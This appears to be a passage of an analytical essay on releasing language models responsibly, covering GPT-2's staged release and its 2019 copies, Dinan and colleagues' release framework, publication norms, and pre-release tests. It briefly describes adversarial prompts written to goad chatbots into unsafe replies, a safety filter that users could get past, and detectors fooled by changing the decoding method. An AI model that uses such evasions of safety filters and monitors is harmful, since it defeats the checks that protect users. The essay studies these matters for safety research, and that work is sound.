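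*Transparency.* Most people would skip a long document listing every risk. Dinan and colleagues cite research which found that privacy notices of medium length informed people best. The group therefore writes half a page and states in the first line that the companion is a computer program. It writes a separate page for relatives, because a mother who fears that the chatbot is ruining her son suffers from that fear even if she is wrong.

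*Feedback.* A button for reporting problems will catch insults but is unlikely to catch dependence, since people who have come to rely on the chatbot have little reason to complain about it. The group therefore arranges interviews as well. It also keeps the right to switch the demo off, which is normally the main safeguard of hosted access, but in this trial that would take a companion away from the people most attached to it. Before the trial begins, the group should plan how to end it.

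Suppose that after eight weeks, 150 of the 200 participants feel less lonely and 5 have almost stopped seeing their friends. Should the group open the chatbot to the public? Dinan and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which a companion comforts millions of people and harms a handful. They observe that a utilitarian, who adds up benefits and harms, may answer differently from someone who puts each person's rights first.

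### No threshold, and no rule about whose values win

The eight parts improved the imaginary trial a good deal by leading the group to prefer a demo to published weights and to notice the relatives. The framework does not settle the final question, and Dinan and colleagues did not intend it to. They wrote that it is "not meant to be prescriptive" and that it should not block the release of beneficial research "except in extreme circumstances", which they do not define. A group could therefore work through all eight parts, find serious harm and publish anyway without departing from the framework.

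It is reasonable not to set a universal threshold, because a rate of rude replies that 50 colleagues would laugh off could be intolerable in a service for millions, and cultures disagree about what is rude. But each group could still write down its own threshold before seeing its results. The companion's makers, for example, might commit to stopping if the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice even once. Without such a commitment, researchers interpret their results after spending a year on a model, when they most want to publish it.

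Dinan and colleagues also leave open whose values should prevail. They say the best trade-off is rarely universal, and they offer ways to reach a desired balance "regardless of what that desired balance is". In practice, the researchers will choose that balance, since they run the procedure and make the decision.

The founders of value-sensitive design had not solved this problem either. Friedman and colleagues conceded in the 2017 survey that how to balance competing values "is not obvious", and took "progress, not perfection" as their motto. They did at least ask designers to justify leaving a group out and to be open about their own values, but neither request is among the eight parts of the 2021 framework.

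The procedure also includes little empirical investigation, the part of the original method that involves studying people. Envisioning impact is conceptual, and the tests published with the paper are technical. Dinan and colleagues recommend consulting the communities that a model may affect, but their concrete suggestions for a group publishing weights are other researchers, potential users and a workshop. An ethnic group that the model tends to insult might never hear of it. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, later started from the question "whose values get embedded in these agents?" and proposed that developers design chatbots with the people concerned. This gives those people a say before the model exists, although somebody still has to choose whom to invite.

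Dinan and colleagues argued that the demand for a fixed standard misunderstands safety. They wanted to move away from safety as "the absence of risk" and towards resilience, the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. Tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none. Values also change, sometimes quickly. In 2019 it was kind of a chatbot to tell someone to go out and meet their friends, but a few months later Covid-19 restrictions made following that advice illegal in many countries. Developers should therefore build models that they can adapt quickly, and keep checking whether their tests still measure the right thing.

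The case for resilience is persuasive for insults and social norms, where a group can apologise, learn and repair the model. It is much less persuasive for the impostor effect, because someone who mixes alcohol with opioids on a chatbot's advice may die before anyone can learn from the mistake. Resilience also depends on being able to change a system after release, so it favours demos over published weights, or at least giving weights only to people whom the makers can still reach. Dinan and colleagues presented both forms of release and expressed no preference.

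### The 2022 version, and one real decision

The same seven people published a revised version, *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), at a conference in Edinburgh in September 2022. It kept the eight parts and the two cases but dropped the names of the three effects and the software tests, which had appeared in a separate paper, *SafetyKit*, that May. It also removed the sentence about not blocking beneficial research, without adding a threshold in its place.

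Some of the changes answer the objections above. Bergman and colleagues made the companion chatbot the running example in their discussion of values. Their main account of safety problems now covered several topics they had earlier excluded, including privacy leaks, energy use and users' attachments to chatbots. They told teams that publish model weights to approach advocacy groups where possible, and teams that open demos to hear from representatives of social groups. They also pointed out that caution has drawbacks. A chatbot that refuses every medical question will withhold harmless general advice like that on public health websites, so developers should count wrongly refused questions as well as missed emergencies.

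They described the work as "a theoretical paper", and both of its cases are still imaginary. A real case had appeared a month earlier, in August 2022, when Meta (formerly Facebook) released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot in three sizes with up to 175 billion parameters. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had followed the 2021 framework in deciding how to release the chatbot.

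The team did what both imaginary cases describe. Anyone could download the two smaller models, with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access to the largest. The team published its code, a model card and a training log. It also opened a public demo to adults in the United States who accepted the terms of use, with a page of questions and answers about the risks and an email address for comments.

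It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused. Shuster and colleagues specifically credited it with the email address. They attributed the different treatment of model sizes to OpenAI's report on GPT-2, and the application process to Meta's earlier release of OPT. BlenderBot 3 was also not an independent trial of the framework, because Y-Lan Boureau was an author of both papers and Emily Dinan advised on the release. The team went well beyond the advice in how widely it gave access. The framework's imaginary demo was for a small group, with a password and a cap on numbers, while BlenderBot 3 was open to all adults in a large country.

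The team tested the largest model before adding any safety measures. When testers sent messages meant to provoke it, automatic tools flagged 27.8% of its replies as unsafe, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot, though it did better than its predecessor on gentler messages. The team then added a safety filter, which it admitted users could get past, and released the model. It published these figures, as the framework recommends, but there was no threshold the model had to meet, and the team did not say what figure would have stopped the release.

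Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot on its conversations with the public, some of whom would try to teach it abuse or falsehoods. They set a firmer condition for models trained this way, which must not be deployed until there had been "a sufficient study" of how the new data affected their safety. They did not say how much study would be sufficient.

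## Whether one laboratory's restraint can work without shared rules

OpenAI could decide when to publish GPT-2 but could not stop other groups from training and publishing something similar first. Staged release would gain time only if those groups also waited or if the model was hard to copy.

There were many such groups. Shevlane noted that the papers at one leading AI conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. Universities usually supply more than half of such papers, and they have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

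A simple sum shows why the number matters. Suppose six groups each copy a model, and each is 90% likely to keep its copy private. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If 20 groups can build the same model and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all of them withhold it is 12%. The group least worried about harm in effect decides for everyone, a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors called the unilateralist's curse. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

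### The copies of 2019

The table lists the main models similar to GPT-2 that other groups built that year. OpenAI kept the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, private until 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Group | Largest model | What the group did with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Hugging Face | Its own version of GPT-2 | Held back larger models until OpenAI published |
| May | Grover team | 1.5 billion | Emailed them to researchers, then published them in September |
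| June | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | Announced their release, then withheld them |
| June | Researchers at Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | Withheld them |
| August | AI21, an Israeli company | Not stated | Published only a version with 345 million parameters |
| August | NVIDIA, a chip maker | 8.3 billion | Withheld them but published the training code |
| August | Two students at Brown University | 1.5 billion | Published them |
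| September | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Published them |

The Grover team started in April and published its paper in late May. Zellers checked the researchers who asked for the largest model by searching their names on Google, which Shevlane called very insecure. Unlike OpenAI, the team published its training code. It also published detectors of every size. Each detector was adapted from a generator, so Shevlane wondered whether an attacker could turn a detector back into a generator.

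Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and had never built a model of this type. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need" and that the rest was mainly code to feed in the text and run the training.

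He could not have paid for the training himself. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that gives researchers free computing, lent him machines whose use he valued at about $43,000. He had nearly given up because his machines had too little memory when the programme's staff wrote to ask what he thought of the service. After learning what he was attempting, they offered him a far larger system.

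OpenAI's warnings were part of the attraction for Leahy, who thought that they would put off established researchers, but that for somebody like him "it was much cooler to do something scary". In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff did not change his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed it by arguing that a habit of caution mattered more than this particular model. Leahy decided that researchers should be able to delay a release without being mocked, and that he had contributed to the problem.

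Leahy's is the best-known case of someone respecting OpenAI's wishes, but it is a weak test of restraint because his copy did not work well. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he gave its perplexity on three standard benchmarks, where lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On the LAMBADA test, Leahy's copy scored worse than 99, the record that GPT-2 had broken. Leahy doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he believed its faults were easy to fix and that others could use his weights as a shortcut to a better model. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data, time and money.

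Leahy's change of mind also depended on luck. *The hacker learns to trust*, an online discussion of the episode, records that Shlegeris would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had raised the matter with OpenAI privately. One participant argued that Leahy's refusal to publish was purely symbolic, since the model posed no real danger. Another replied that an argument had changed Leahy's mind. Both could be right, and neither gives much reason to expect another student to make the same decision.

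Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown, published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had observed that nobody had yet released a model of that size. OpenGPT-2 scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests but better than the second largest. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they had adapted Grover's training code and reused most of its settings. They wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed such a model was hard to reproduce, since "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" had done so.

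Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that a single training run cost about $50,000 in computing. The students trained ten models, using about $500,000 of free computing from Google, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a model for under $10,000.

The Brown students had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no reply. OpenAI spoke to Leahy within a day of hearing from him, and he withheld his model. A reply might not have stopped the students, because they had asked about engineering and because OpenAI's own arguments had not persuaded Leahy, but OpenAI missed a chance to try to dissuade them. OpenAI did not hear from the Grover team or Salesforce before they published.

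To train their copy, the students also had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages. They released their version as OpenWebText, which made later replications easier. In April 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### Why Google paid for the copies

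Grover, Leahy's copy, OpenGPT-2 and Salesforce's CTRL all ran on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out. NVIDIA sells a rival kind. Developers have to write a large model's code for a particular chip, so people who build on that code tend to keep using the same chip. Gokaslan said that Google wanted papers that people could produce only on TPUs, and that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for them. NVIDIA responded by publishing code for training even larger models on its own chips. Gokaslan thought a high school student with enough money could use that code to train one.

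Gokaslan recalled that after the publicity around Leahy, Google's cloud staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because they feared headlines about Google giving out "dangerous compute". Five months later, Google's researchers withheld their own chatbot, Meena, because of concerns about safety and bias. Google had thus helped outsiders copy a model that another laboratory had withheld because of its risks, and then withheld its own model for similar reasons.

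OpenAI addressed its appeal for restraint to AI researchers, but chip sellers had at least as much influence on how fast copies appeared, and they had a commercial incentive to speed them up. A rule that covered only researchers would not have removed that incentive.

### The companies that held back

Several companies followed OpenAI, though few seem to have shared its fears. Hugging Face wrote in May that it was "aligning" itself with OpenAI and would not release a bigger model before OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 said people overestimated the danger of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, but it held back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

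Cameron of OpenAI said that NVIDIA kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity. In early 2020 Microsoft also withheld a model with 17 billion parameters, which Cameron attributed to concern about the risks of generated text. He believed that OpenAI had changed the incentives by making "a loud enough noise" that journalists now asked about harm. His account is second-hand and favorable to OpenAI. Shevlane tried to interview the researchers on these projects at the large companies but could not.

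Courtesy and fear of bad press can persuade a company to wait a few months, especially if everyone expects the wait to be short. They would probably not be enough if a long delay cost the company money. Still, AI21 waited even though it disagreed about the danger. That is encouraging for anyone who wants shared rules, because a rule is useful only if people follow it even when they disagree with it in a particular case.

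Shevlane thought that companies found restraint easier than universities did because companies have managers. A corporate laboratory usually reviews papers before publication and can block them, and it employs lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about consequences. A European doctoral student told him that a company paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow its norms.

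A company that can quietly withhold a dangerous model can also suppress research about the danger. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. The company said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected that it disliked the subject. Gebru left amid the controversy.

### What four to seven months were worth

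Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. That range seems to reflect when similar models became available. Somebody with a plausible name and email address might have obtained the largest Grover by June. Anyone could download OpenGPT-2 after six months, and CTRL and the largest Grover after about seven.

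The delay could keep the model from people who would have misused it in those months, and give everyone else time to prepare.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 seems to have done little to prevent misuse. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse after the February announcement. Those people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the time OpenAI released the second model in May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage. If they were right, OpenAI's warning helped create the interest it was monitoring. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, so the delay did not keep the technology from states.

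This doesn't make the delay a mistake, since OpenAI could not have known in February how few people were waiting for the weights. The main argument for the delay is therefore that it gave OpenAI and its partners time to prepare. They learned a good deal in those months but had no reliable detector by November. OpenAI also hoped for a discussion that would lead to common rules on publication, and that discussion did take place.

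### Ratchets and defectors

In July 2019, while the copies were appearing, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge set out in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* what such rules would have to deal with. They used "synthetic media" to mean text, images, sound and video that a program has made or altered.

Researchers described how a new ability turns into regular misuse. First, people with bad intentions have to notice it and believe that it will help them. Next, they have to turn it into something they can use, which depends on the skills they can hire, how easily they can reproduce the work, and whether it fits what they already do. A gang that runs telephone scams, for example, could add a cloned voice without changing anything else. Finally, they will give up unless the results are worth the effort.

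Ovadya and Whittlestone called this path toward easier use an "access ratchet", because a technology that has become easy to use does not become hard again. They warned that a published method nobody has misused yet may be at an early point on the path, though researchers often treat the lack of misuse as proof that the method is harmless. Face2Face, which changes a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product. Websites that generate fake faces were much further along, since anybody could use one to illustrate a false account. GPT-2's weights were between the two, since using them took some programming skill but not much.

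They also distinguished three kinds of hazard in research:

- A *product hazard* is finished software that someone can use for harm with almost no skill.
- A *data hazard* is detailed material, such as weights or training code, that helps people who have some skill.
- An *attention hazard* is publicity that gives people an idea they had not had.

Remedies for different hazards can conflict. Warning the public about a model may persuade technology companies to build defences, but it also alerts criminals to the model's value. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights to limit a data hazard, but its announcement put the model in newspapers, which created an attention hazard. Leahy's account of why he copied GPT-2 suggests that the publicity partly undid the effect of withholding the weights.

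Ovadya and Whittlestone listed four reasons why limiting access might fail. Research may advance so gradually that nobody can say which step is dangerous. Many of the field's ordinary goals, such as building a program that converses convincingly, are also useful to attackers. Two pieces of work that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together, which is roughly what happened when the Brown students combined Grover's training code with OpenAI's description of GPT-2. Finally, some groups may ignore an agreement and gain an advantage over those that keep it, which they called the "defector problem".

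Other fields had faced similar difficulties, and Ovadya and Whittlestone looked at three of them:

- Biologists assign each microbe to a safety level, which an outside body defines, and local governments send inspectors.
- Computer security specialists have organisations that coordinate when to disclose a flaw.
- Research on human subjects goes before a review board, which treats low-risk studies lightly and can suspend a project that it has already approved.

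Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that having such rules did not prove that people followed them or that they worked. Their suggestions for AI were milder than any of the three. They wanted researchers to study the risks with outside experts, hold regular workshops at conferences, and set up institutions to reduce the burden of careful releases. They took no position on when to withhold anything.

These suggestions would have helped groups that wanted to be careful, but they included no way to deal with a group that ignored them. The 2019 record suggests that a check might have worked when researchers sought computing power. Leahy and the Brown students both needed a large amount of it and got it from the same office at Google. That office could have asked how they planned to release their models and set terms for any release as a condition of the loan.

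### The Partnership on AI's questions

The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, tried to bring the laboratories together. In March 2019 it and OpenAI held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses as part of their existing pre-publication review, but they did not agree. A member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that one guest, a leader at a major laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to consider adding such a check.

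OpenAI wrote in its August post that it was difficult to talk to other groups about unpublished models, because the systems were commercially sensitive and it was unclear whom to contact in each organisation. A common forum could at least make it clear whom to contact.

In June OpenAI and the Partnership began drawing up questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had reported that some member organisations were trying out processes based on this work, and gave Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL as an example. Salesforce was the first laboratory to apply the shared questions to a large language model, and it went on to release one bigger than the model OpenAI was still withholding. This broke no rule, because the questions were meant only to prompt reflection, so two laboratories could both answer them carefully and one could still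 undercut the other's decision to withhold a model.

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations for responsible publication. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work. It also asked research leaders to consider those consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who point them out, and conferences to consider them in peer review. The recommendations were more concrete than a list of questions and gave tasks to people with some power over researchers, but they still left each laboratory to decide what to release.

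### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have more influence over researchers than associations do, because careers depend on publishing at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS became the first large AI conference to use that influence by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) described the official instructions as sparse. NeurIPS told authors to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". Reviewers could also refer a paper to a separate team of ethics experts.

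Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out this way, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. Theoretical papers opted out at a rate of 25%, compared with 2% for papers on applications.

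Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, a statement used "positive" or a synonym 4.6 times and "negative" or a synonym 3.6 times. Words for limitations appeared less than half as often as words for strengths. Counting words is crude and may understate the imbalance, since a sentence such as "we see no negative effects" adds to the negative count.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It alone raised the average for papers on language from 223 words to 340. OpenAI already employed people to think about misuse, so the longest response came from a laboratory that hardly needed the requirement. Ashurst and colleagues did find other authors who had examined ethical problems thoroughly, and they thought a first attempt with so little guidance could not show what such a rule might achieve. They wanted clearer expectations and better incentives.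 An author who describes a serious danger in a paper gives reviewers a reason to hesitate and gains little in return.

NeurIPS required authors to include an impact statement in 2020, but it did not require them to test for the harms they named or to change what they released. A group could put its model's weights online whatever its statement said. In 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist, on which authors reported, among many other things, whether they had discussed negative effects on society. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility.

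### OPT-175B and the reach of voluntary rules

Meta's release of OPT-175B in May 2022 is one of the few times a developer cited shared rules when releasing a large model. Its researchers wrote that they were following the Partnership on AI's recommendations for individual researchers by disclosing how they had trained the model. They published their code and a training logbook that included failures. Anyone could download the smaller models in the family, but researchers had to apply for access to OPT-175B.

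The recommendations seem to have affected what Meta disclosed more than whom it gave the model to. They called for disclosure, and Meta disclosed an unusual amount. But they did not specify who should get the weights, so another group could have followed the same advice and released its weights to everyone or to no one. Meta's solution resembles what the Grover team had done in 2019, before the recommendations existed.

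A government could go further and bind groups that do not want to cooperate. Jack Clark, formerly of OpenAI, supported some regulation of large models but worried that it would be hard to undo. He wrote that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give up a power once they have it (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Ovadya and Whittlestone had used the same image for published technology. Waiting risks the release of technology that cannot be withdrawn, while acting early risks rules that are hard to remove, so much depends on how long restraint can give people to decide.

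### How long a model stays ahead

Other groups took about two years to share a downloadable model as large as GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and OPT-175B, which was the same size, reached approved researchers in May 2022. In July 2022 the BigScience project published BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, for anyone to download. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so training it took far more computing than a student could expect to borrow. Hosted access probably also slowed copying, because people who could use GPT-3 had less reason to copy it.

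Falling costs also make it easier for others to reproduce a model that a laboratory withholds. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest GPT-2 for that price. OpenAI released that size on the first day, so $20 is not the cost of reproducing a model it withheld, though people sometimes quote it as the cost of GPT-2 in general. The largest model has about 12 times as many parameters, and training cost rises roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Training it on the same text would therefore have cost about $240 in 2024, and more with longer training. The $240 is still roughly a hundredth of what the Brown students' run cost five years earlier.

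No laboratory today would be withholding something like GPT-2, so the more useful figure is how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag as of 3 December 2026 by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

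The result depends on the test, as other estimates show.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Overall ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
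| The same analysis | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is wider on secret tests, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. It also appears wider in cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry. An overall score may therefore understate how much time a laboratory gains by keeping its weights private. Raschka added that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so a laboratory that keeps a model secret could stay ahead for longer than his figures indicate.

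These lags are close to the four to seven months of 2019, but the causes have changed. In 2019 some groups that could have published a rival to GPT-2 chose to wait. Today several developers have a policy of publishing their strongest models, and the lag mostly reflects how long they need to catch up.

Raschka's two figures also show that an agreement's effect depends on who joins it. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, the lag on his measure would remain 93 days, because the leading open model is Chinese. If Chinese developers stopped and American ones continued, it would rise to about 177 days, assuming that no other country had a better model. An agreement that left out either country would therefore lengthen the lag by at most about three months.

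## What tests before release could show

Delaying a release is of little use unless the developers learn something in the meantime. During 2019, OpenAI and its partners tested how credible people found GPT-2's text, whether extremists could adapt the model, and whether software could detect its output. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues published ready-made tests for chatbots along with their release framework. All of these tests measured things that were easier to measure than harm itself, such as how believable a story sounded, and developers had to judge what the results implied about release.

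### How credible readers found GPT-2

Solaiman and colleagues describe two rounds of surveys run by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch. In the first, Kreps and McCain had each of the three larger models continue a *New York Times* article about 20 times, and kept only the few most readable results. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles.

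Hand-picking imitates a patient propagandist, but it hides differences between models, because even a poor model writes a few good stories. Kreps and McCain therefore removed the human selection in the second round, which they dated October 2019. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story apiece. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, which amounts to subtracting 2:

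credibility = believable + accurate + clear − 2

The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. Only the first increase was statistically significant. OpenAI cited the small second increase as a reason to publish the largest model.

The 0.19 difference was not significant but may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. Even so, it equals only about a fifth of a step on one of the three questions, so on average the largest model was barely more credible.

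The average may be the wrong thing to compare, though, because a propagandist can discard the bad stories. Of the 200 readers of the largest model's stories, 38 gave a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the next size down. At those rates, a propagandist who wanted 100 such stories would need to generate about 530 with the largest model and about 710 with the smaller one. The largest model would save about a quarter of the work, which is useful but hardly a new ability, and a gap of 10 readers could easily be due to chance. On the evidence it had, OpenAI was right that the last step up in size added little credibility.

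The survey gives less support to the releases OpenAI had made before it. In October, Kreps and McCain found only one significant increase, and it came from the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had published in August and could no longer withhold. Their respondents were also quite trusting of stories from the 355-million-parameter model, which had been public since May. One noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but others called the stories well researched. Across the models, many people explained away the errors they saw. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said that the story had no human author.

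These findings cover one news topic and people's impressions of a single article. Kreps and McCain did not test whether the stories changed anyone's opinion, and their results are of little use for judging the risk of phishing, fake reviews or impersonation, which OpenAI had also named as dangers.

### Whether extremists could adapt it

The Middlebury researchers had no good way to score the ideology of the extremist text from their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, so they compared its vocabulary and topics with those of the writings used for fine-tuning. The output mostly kept to the intended ideology, but the model trained on far-right texts once argued against Christianity for a few lines, apparently because its source had set out opponents' arguments to rebut them.

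This research showed that fine-tuning could produce consistent extremist prose, but not that the prose would recruit anyone or that extremists were short of propaganda. The researchers planned to ask experts and ordinary readers whether they could distinguish it from real extremist writing, but OpenAI released the full model before they had run the survey. The research would have been a reason to withhold the largest model only if it had also shown that this model wrote better propaganda than the smaller ones, which anyone could already fine-tune.

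The same team tried the Grover detector on text from its fine-tuned models. The detector missed most of it but hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, and the researchers thought this could still be useful against a whole network of accounts. Suppose a network posts 1,000 articles and the detector flags 20. If the detector wrongly flags one human-written article in 1,000, a network posting only human writing would get about one flag, so 20 are good grounds for suspicion. If it wrongly flags one in 100, that network would get about 10, and 20 flags are much weaker evidence. The team's sample was too small to tell those two error rates apart reliably.

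### How well OpenAI could detect its own model

OpenAI's first detector for GPT-2 text, published in May 2019, used only the words and pairs of words a text contained. Half the test texts came from GPT-2, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When GPT-2 picked from all possible words according to its probabilities, the detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. When GPT-2 picked only among the 40 most probable words, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. In another trial, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, and accuracy dropped to 76%.

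By November OpenAI had a better detector, made by training RoBERTa, a language model designed to fill in missing words, to separate GPT-2's output from web pages. It was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but the figure depended heavily on how the generator chose its words. The table shows the detector's accuracy on text from that model. Nucleus sampling, the third method, picks from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

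| Detector's training text | Tested on free choice | Tested on the top 40 words | Tested on nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 words | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector in the first row had learned the traces of one decoding method, and it did no better than chance when the generator sampled freely. Anyone with the weights can change the decoding method, so a high score against one method is weak evidence that a detector would catch a determined opponent. Researchers invented nucleus sampling after OpenAI had released the smallest GPT-2 in February 2019, so OpenAI could not have included it in a test before that release.

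Detection accuracy also depended on length. It passed 90% only when a text reached about 70 English words, which is longer than many of the social media posts that OpenAI had worried about. Solaiman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which text generated from the most probable words was the hardest for readers to recognise as a machine's, but the easiest for software.

A common argument for publishing generators was that a generator is the best defence against its own text, as the Grover team had claimed. But OpenAI found that a detector based on RoBERTa worked better than one of the same size based on GPT-2. A RoBERTa detector can be trained on samples of the generator's output, and OpenAI had published samples from its largest model in May. Defenders therefore needed the weights mainly to prepare for fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's claim that releasing the weights would help detection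 is reasonable for those versions but weak for the original GPT-2.

### The chatbot tests of 2021

The harm in a chatbot's reply depends on the message before it, so Dinan and colleagues varied that message in their tests. According to ParlAI's *Safety Bench*, the documentation for the tests, the automatic ones need only a way to send text and receive a reply. People can therefore run them on a hosted model without having its weights.

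The first test looked for offensive replies, the instigator effect. It used 180 inputs in each of four settings:

- *Safe:* pleasant conversations by paid workers, who had instructions to avoid offensive language.
- *Real-world noise:* posts from Twitter.
- *Unsafe:* messages that people had labelled as unsafe.
- *Adversarial:* conversations in which paid workers tried to goad a chatbot into saying something unsafe, taken from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020).

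The team then checked each reply with three tools: a list of offensive words, a classifier that Facebook's researchers had trained to recognise unsafe messages, and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged. Kuki is a chatbot that works mostly from hand-written rules. GPT-2 is not a chatbot, so the team shortened its output to resemble a reply.

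| System | Safe | Real-world noise | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 1.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 2.8 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| DialoGPT | 8.9 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Kuki | 6.1 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |

BlenderBot did best in polite conversation and worst on Twitter posts. Facebook had fine-tuned BlenderBot on the same collection that the polite conversations came from, which probably helped. A developer who tested it only on polite conversations would have greatly overestimated how well it would behave on a public website.

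DialoGPT and Kuki also appear safer when people try to provoke them than when people are simply rude. Dinan and colleagues suggested that the provocations were subtler, so the chatbots may have failed to recognise them, or the tools scoring the replies may have failed to detect offence. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, though the two have opposite implications for release.

The three tools rarely flagged the same replies. In the safe setting, none of the five systems gave a reply that all three flagged. The classifier flagged BlenderBot for saying it was "more of a whiskey guy", perhaps because the other person might be under age. BlenderBot's 2.8% in that setting represents only five replies, so one flagged reply changes the figure noticeably.

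### What a passing score meant

Dinan and colleagues tested the tools themselves on 500 messages that people had already labelled. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that a tool catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 6.9% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| Safety classifier | 49.3% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
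| Perspective | 34.6% | 82.4% | 68.4% |

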